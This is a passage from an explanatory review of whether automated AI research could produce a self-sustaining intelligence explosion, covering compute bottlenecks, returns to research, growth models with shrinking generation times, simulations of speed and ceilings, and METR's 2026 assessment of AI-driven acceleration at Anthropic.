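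Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, the first result fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes compute and labour mild complements.

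### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks factories provide only weak evidence about AI research. In most of those studies, the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would raise cognitive labour by several orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, economists find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies invent new ways of working that suit the labour and machinery they have. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. The studies also cover only extra workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher in a company were as good as its best.

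He also points out that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and those get larger too. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for ten years, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. That is a good reason to doubt that such experiments strictly limit progress in algorithms. It doesn't show that they are unimportant, because laboratories also hired many more researchers over those years, which could have hidden a bottleneck.

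Davidson finds the ceilings implausible. He thinks that if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a laboratory today, they could surely speed up progress more than tenfold by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every part of the software. This would rule out a ρ below about −0.3. His view is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

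He guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so that limited compute would slow an explosion only in its later stages. The first rows of the table support this only in part. With ten times today's labour, the choice of ρ hardly matters, but with a thousand times, the pace at −0.2 is already a third of what it would be at zero. Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, which is a much more demanding standard than self-sustaining acceleration.

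### Improvements that need larger training runs

Training compute could also limit progress, even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. The usual calculation treats an AI's capability as A × T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the compute used to train it, so better algorithms can always make up for a lack of compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which capability is T times the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also increases.

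The evidence that Transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs suggests that the benefits of some real improvements depend on scale. Automated researchers with fixed compute might therefore discover excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them. But the problem may be smaller than past experience suggests, because developers expected their compute to grow and so had good reason to look for methods that suited large runs. A laboratory with no prospect of more chips would look for methods that suited the compute it had, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent.

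### Better researchers and more of them

The Jones model counts research effort in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this absurd in AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and separates the share of tasks that AI can do at all from how much AI gets done on them per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, and faster progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

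If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human work limits how fast research can go. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the tasks with unlimited speed. The human researchers can all move to the other 10 per cent, which gives those tasks ten times as many people. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, it can go at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly replace one another, which raises the limit to about 370 times the original speed, but research can't exceed that limit until AI can do more of the tasks.

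If AI can do more tasks but isn't more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. The number of AI researchers doesn't increase, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows.

Each condition has its own version of r, which must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, as shown in the table of estimates, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate uses the cost of running AI as far as possible, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can have. Efficiency here also includes doing better work on the same task.

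Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so for the share that AI can do, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons:

1. Since 2023, the best AI's 50 per cent time horizon has doubled every 131 days.
2. About 46 per cent of this growth comes from better software, and the rest from more training compute, which the model holds fixed.
3. The human completion times in METR's own test set show how much work is in long tasks. By Tadepalli's fit, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that was left.
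4. Dividing the resulting growth by that of research effort, and adjusting for how well tasks replace one another, gives a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

This second return looks well above 1, but the third step depends on only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the return would have been about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much of what researchers do.

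Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs. In 49 per cent of them, AI both took on new tasks and became efficient fast enough to meet the model's definition of an explosion. In 37 per cent, AI took on new tasks fast enough but didn't become efficient fast enough. The reverse happened in 7 per cent, and neither happened fast enough in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since the input ranges only reflect how far published estimates disagree.

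Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. Tadepalli therefore suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should concentrate on efficiency. At the central estimate, lowering its return by about 6 per cent would be enough, but the interval is so wide that no government could know whether it had lowered the return enough.

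The model has two important gaps. It has no experimental compute, so it leaves out the bottleneck that Davidson and his critics argue about and could overstate the acceleration. It also assumes that AI never does every task, and represents an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely a more efficient worker, which could understate what such an AI would do.

### Fifteen per cent per point

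Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to describe research tasks at all. They measure how strongly each part of the loop responds to the one before it, as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. A self-sustaining acceleration requires that

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

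The return to research is again r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score, and assume that better algorithms raise it as much as an equal increase in compute would. Multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 ECI points, so the condition holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

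Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7.1 points to a model's ECI score. If each point adds a continuously compounded 15.4 per cent to research effort, 7.1 points triple that effort, which is just enough to triple efficiency again. The threshold is therefore 15.4 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

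Cunningham and colleagues calculated the actual figure from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at the start and a fourfold one at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would raise research effort 1.9-fold, well short of the threefold increase needed.

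The fourfold figure is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR has since measured productivity at Anthropic more directly. Research also speeds up less than the engineers do, because much of the work is waiting for experiments. Both corrections would put the true figure further below 15 per cent.

But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness was rising quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the first eight points made researchers 1.4 times as productive and the next eight brought them to four times their original productivity. The gain over the last eight points would then be about 14 per cent per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

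The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 per cent, because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, while research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, which is less than AI already seems to contribute. If efficiency is growing 2.5-fold, the threshold is about 18 per cent. Research effort may also be growing much faster than it was. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match, the return to research has fallen and the threshold is higher.

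A growth spurt would take a laboratory past the threshold only briefly. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before. Efficiency would at most double, and the acceleration would then stop until AI could help with the other half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts first in work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. The new abilities might be equally narrow, with AI getting much better at optimising algorithms and hardly better at most other jobs.

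All these conditions assume fixed compute, but a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback from this investment adds to the feedback from software. On their scale, where the threshold is 1, a gain of 9 per cent per point puts the software feedback at about 0.56, so investment would have to supply the other 0.44 for AI progress to keep accelerating. That acceleration wouldn't be self-sustaining in the strict sense, because compute would be growing too.

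## How fast and how far could such growth go?

AI research that sustains its own acceleration would probably not accelerate for ever. Each research cycle takes time, and once developers can't shorten it any further, growth would settle into a fast exponential and later level off. AI could still make years of progress in a single year. In one set of simulations, the chance of three years' progress in one year without any new hardware was about 60 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on a guess about how much AI would speed up research at the start.

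### Why smooth equations reach infinity

Economists usually describe the loop with a differential equation, which gives the rate of growth at every instant. Ord starts from a simple version:

dA/dt = kA^m

A is some measure of AI ability and k sets the pace. If the exponent m is 1, A grows exponentially. If m is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. In the Jones model with fixed compute, this happens when r is above 1.

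Suppose m is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1. A doubles in half a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. If m is only 1.1, A still reaches infinity, but after ten years.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass human level, gives the usual account of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing and the growth ends in infinity. Ord shows that a rising rate isn't enough to make a quantity infinite. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another. The growth rate then rises without limit, but A stays finite at every date. This is a narrow exception among smooth equations, and a little duplicated work would remove it.

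Smooth equations reach infinity so easily because they assume that every gain, however small, starts speeding up research the instant somebody makes it.

### Loops that take time

Real feedback works in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research, each step can take months or years.

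If every step takes the same time, A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. If the gains in the equation with m = 2 feed back only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million in the fifth year.

So A can become infinite only if the generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop, keeps shrinking towards zero. Ord proves that two conditions must both hold:

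1. The generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher of paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. A must grow past every limit as the steps accumulate, though each step may add less than the last.

Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth step takes 1/n months, the steps take infinitely long in total, so A never becomes infinite, even if each step multiplies it by 2^A. But if the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 months, all the infinitely many steps finish within about 101 months, and A becomes infinite by then even if the nth step adds only 1/n to it.

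Doubling times don't reveal the difference. Suppose each generation takes a month, and A doubles in the first month, quadruples in the second, grows eightfold in the third, and so on. Its doubling time falls from a month to half a month to a third of a month and continues towards zero, even though each generation still takes a month.

### Solomonoff's example

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop whose steps get shorter. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Together, the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

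Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a smooth equation in which the cost of computing at first halved every four years. The equation gave infinite capacity after about four and a half years if a year's spending initially bought AI equal to the entire computer science community, and after about 11 years with a tenth of that spending. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and forecast only that capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

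Now suppose each step takes at least a certain time, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new generation of chips. The table shows computing speed relative to the start.

| End of year | No minimum | Minimum of three months | Minimum of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 16 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 32 |

If each doubling takes at least three months, growth follows Solomonoff's pattern for 3.75 years and then becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year. If each takes at least a year, speed only doubles each year. Even these columns are optimistic, because they assume that each doubling needs the same amount of research, whereas faster chips have taken more and more labour and money.

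### Why a rising growth rate proves little

The growth rate of AI ability could keep rising without ability ever becoming infinite. Suppose some measure of ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points. After a year the measure would be about 310 times its starting value, and it would remain finite at every later date. Anyone who saw the first three months and knew only the standard equation would wrongly conclude that it was heading for infinity.

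If growth were truly hyperbolic, the growth rate could rise from 10 to 15 to 30 per cent a month at monthly intervals, then become infinite one month later. Measurements of AI ability are so noisy that nobody could reliably tell the two patterns apart in time.

Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth unless we already know the form of the equation. Slow growth can be followed by much faster growth. This limits what we can learn from thresholds such as the 15 per cent per benchmark point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Crossing such a threshold is some evidence of an explosion, but Ord would also want to know whether the returns are rising or falling, and how far the generation time can shrink.

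The speed of AI progress is a poor guide to whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more money, compute or staff can speed up progress without pushing the loop past the threshold where it becomes self-sustaining. A loop with long delays could already be past that threshold before its growth looked unusual.

### Which loops can get shorter?

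Ord gives three examples of loops that take very different amounts of time. An agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades.

The scaffold loop is already short enough, but it improves only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its tools while the underlying model stays the same should soon run out of useful changes. AI might greatly shorten the lithography loop, but people or robots would still have to build and test the machines.

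Training is the most important case for a software explosion. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) put a leading training run at about three months and the gap between leading models at one to two years. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter gw estimates that the largest runs take three to four months and that two recent OpenAI models were five to six months apart. These figures are informal, and the second covers only one pair of models. If they are roughly right, developers have shortened the time between models but not the training runs.

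If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer could also train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought's central estimate is that software must improve by five doublings before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

Retraining causes a larger delay if full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes months. In one of Forethought's toy models, software reaches infinity in 8 months without retraining, 16 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and 27 months if it takes 100 days. With much more aggressive assumptions, the three figures are 1.3, 3.2 and 4.6 months. The model reaches infinity because it lets training improve continuously, with no minimum duration, so its results are more useful for comparing delays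 than for predicting dates. Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model can also help without any retraining.

Each generation could also take longer. According to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and checking each new system may take more work. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

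### From human speed to a plateau

If generation times have a minimum and each trip round the loop improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects growth to go through these phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and ability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the loop gets shorter, so the growth rate rises. Growth is faster than exponential in this phase.
3. The loop reaches its minimum duration. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
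4. Ability approaches a ceiling and growth levels off.

If each trip added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear.

The ceiling in the fourth phase could come from several places:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments, can't predict a chaotic system far ahead and can lose an unbalanced game.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
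- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same compute.
- **Training data.** Some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on a context that the data leave out.
- **The starting system.** The first AI in the series may have flaws that stop the process early.

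Any of these limits except the first could stop an explosion long before it produced the all-knowing or perfectly rational system that people often imagine. Two explosions that began from different systems could also end at different levels. But a low ceiling or a long generation time wouldn't make progress slow by ordinary standards. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, people would face a decade's worth of progress every year.

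### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to put numbers on the speed and the ceiling in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute then stays fixed. They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

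| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to software R&D (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible gain in efficiency before the ceiling | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |

Davidson and Houlden treat each tenfold gain in efficiency as a year of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. About 60 per cent of the runs fitted at least three years of progress into one year, and about 40 per cent fitted three years into four months. About 20 per cent fitted at least ten years into one. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm.

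The one-year results depend heavily on the immediate speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of past progress, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. In 60 per cent of draws from their range, the immediate speed-up is at least sixfold, enough to achieve this within a year without further acceleration. In 17 per cent, it is at least 20-fold, enough for ten years of total progress. Ignoring the feedback loop and the ceiling therefore gives almost the same results as the full simulation. The loop matters more for shorter bursts, since the immediate speed-up alone would fit three years of total progress into four months in only about 21 per cent of draws.

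The evidence for that speed-up is thin. Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of 10-, 21- and 28-fold, depending on the question, and a simple economic calculation gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements. Their estimate of r involved similar judgements. They started from 1.4, raised it to 4 to allow for smarter models and better post-training, and then cut it to 1.2, mainly because hardware would stop growing and software would be closer to its limits.

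The third assumption is the most speculative. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person uses about 10^24 FLOP to learn over a lifetime and that the first AI able to automate research will take about 10^28 to train. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for a gain of anywhere from 100 to a million times. They then guess that AI learning could become 10^4 to 10^10 times as efficient as a person's, partly because people take in little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time on things unrelated to AI research.

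This range also explains the conclusion about 30-fold progress. If efficiency can rise by a factor of at most 10^16, only 16 years of progress are available, so no run could contain 30 years of it. This conclusion follows from the assumed ceiling, and someone who expects AI to discover a new paradigm has no reason to accept it.

Two variants of the model gave similar results for three years of progress. The first allowed for retraining, which barely changed any of the probabilities, but it assumed that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month training run would have to take nine days. A firm minimum on training time, of the kind Ord expects, would slow progress more in the fastest scenarios. The second variant simulated AI improving gradually before full automation. It used more optimistic values for r and the ceiling,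 and the probability of ten years of progress in one rose to 32 per cent.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that an explosion could compress years of progress into "months or less". The simulations support "months" as a serious possibility, but this support depends on the feedback loop and is weaker than their support for three years of progress in one year.

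### The choice of measure

Philosophers have asked which quantity would grow explosively. *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats specifying that quantity as the first part of any claim of explosive growth. The choice of quantity can make growth appear explosive or hide an explosion.

If an AI gets 95 per cent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month, its average number of tasks per failure goes from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite in the fifth month, when it stops making mistakes. Ability measured this way reaches a singularity, even though the percentage of tasks done correctly has risen in a straight line to 100. Ord compares this infinity to one in early equations for the edge of a black hole, which physicists later removed by changing coordinates.

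METR's time horizon works somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Similarly, unlimited effective compute might not help with work that nobody can score automatically. A percentage score, by contrast, can't go above 100, so it wouldn't show any progress beyond that point.

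Switching between a quantity and its logarithm can't create or remove a singularity, because if the quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But the switch can change whether growth looks faster than exponential, which is what people usually try to read off a chart.

Measures of AI progress already disagree. Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up in 2024 by 90 per cent on its combined index but by 40 per cent on METR's time horizons. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster, though Epoch AI's main conclusions held when it corrected for this. The newest models are harder to measure. Understanding AI reports that METR's time-horizon interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities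 most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The sharpest disagreement concerns the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026, because two combined capability indices show no similar change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. gw's more ordinary explanation for the drop in loss is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used compute it already had. If that is right, OpenAI is catching up, and its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone.

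## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there in 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work. Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, that doesn't show whether the feedback loop can sustain itself.

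### METR at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was developing AI faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The scores included those of unreleased models that Anthropic's employees were already using. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try those models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI, mostly for analysing data.

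Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

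The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, the combined benchmark score. By METR's central estimate, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A benchmark index has no natural unit, so assuming bigger gaps in difficulty between the hardest tasks makes the newest models seem to have advanced further.

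Most of the team judged from this and the redacted evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to tasks with clear goals and gradable answers, and it is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

A doubling is also a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of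 the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. Brinsa describes one researcher who said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

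The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the forum commenter nostalgebraist (2024) suggests a simpler explanation for METR's findings, that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

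Anthropic's scores might also have jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, a family of larger models than the earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this reading is defensible from the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be versions of the same models, so they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

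Anthropic has therefore probably sped up, but it is less certain that AI is the main reason. The reinforcement learning explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's. METR may have had good reasons to reject it, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR used to weigh the explanations.

### Cotra's estimate of the labour required

If AI did double Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

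1. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of past growth instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because METR's estimate is uncertain.
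2. Better algorithms come from labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to L^½K^½, where L is labour and K is experimental compute. If K grows no faster than before, L has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring can't keep up, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses that labour would need to be about 10 times as productive.

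Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table repeats the second step for the whole range that METR finds plausible. Its figures assume that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration and that algorithms previously supplied half of progress.

| Overall pace of progress | Software pace due to AI | Labour needed with equal weights | Labour needed if compute has twice the weight |
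|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times | 18 times |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 18 times | 74 times |

The Cobb–Douglas form matters too, because it lets extra labour replace compute without limit. It corresponds to ρ = 0 in the formula Davidson used for compute bottlenecks. If ρ is −0.4, a two- to threefold software speed-up requires 5 to 22 times as much labour, instead of 4 to 9 times.

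Cotra compares ten times the labour to a time warp in which every researcher at Anthropic gets ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, who would duplicate one another's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea to interpret the earlier claim in its title. A fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was just as happy with no AI but with technical employees who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

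Cotra finds some support in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they answered with emoji reactions on the company's chat system and judged only their own work, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

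Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions even this increase implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Estimates of the gain still range from about 2 to 12 times, and Cotra's calculation can't narrow the range because it starts from the doubling and assumes that AI caused it.

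### Google DeepMind and public discoveries

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

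The following month Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the earlier one could both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, human researchers alone would have slowed down, and AI could have contributed a lot just by keeping progress steady. The later statement may also reflect newer models. In either case, DeepMind's experience shows that AI can write most of a laboratory's code without making its progress much faster.

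If AI were making research much faster in general, the effect might also show up in published discoveries. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a smaller one in mathematics, but no dramatic change in optimisations, which make calculations more efficient. The mathematics result is already out of date. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the forum writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December.

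The optimisation result is the most relevant to the feedback loop, but it is weak evidence against acceleration because companies have good reason to keep their best optimisations secret. METR acknowledges that this limit applies to all its public data.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

The writer and futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. His main claim in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) is that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, the loop's present strength is 0.1 to 0.2, compared with the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' gain of 9 per cent per benchmark point.

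A loop of strength 0.2 adds little to an improvement that comes from outside it. If human researchers make AI 10 per cent better, the better AI adds another 2 per cent, that gain adds 0.4 per cent, and the total never exceeds 12.5 per cent. At a strength of 0.56, the same 10 per cent would eventually become about 23 per cent. The additions would stop shrinking only at a strength of 1 or above.

Naam argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the data, but still predicts that AI will progress faster than nearly any other technology, and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

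Whether the data show acceleration depends partly on the choice of test. WeirdML was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, with a straight line fitting the data best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, so AI progress may have accelerated mainly on the kinds of work that developers train models to do.

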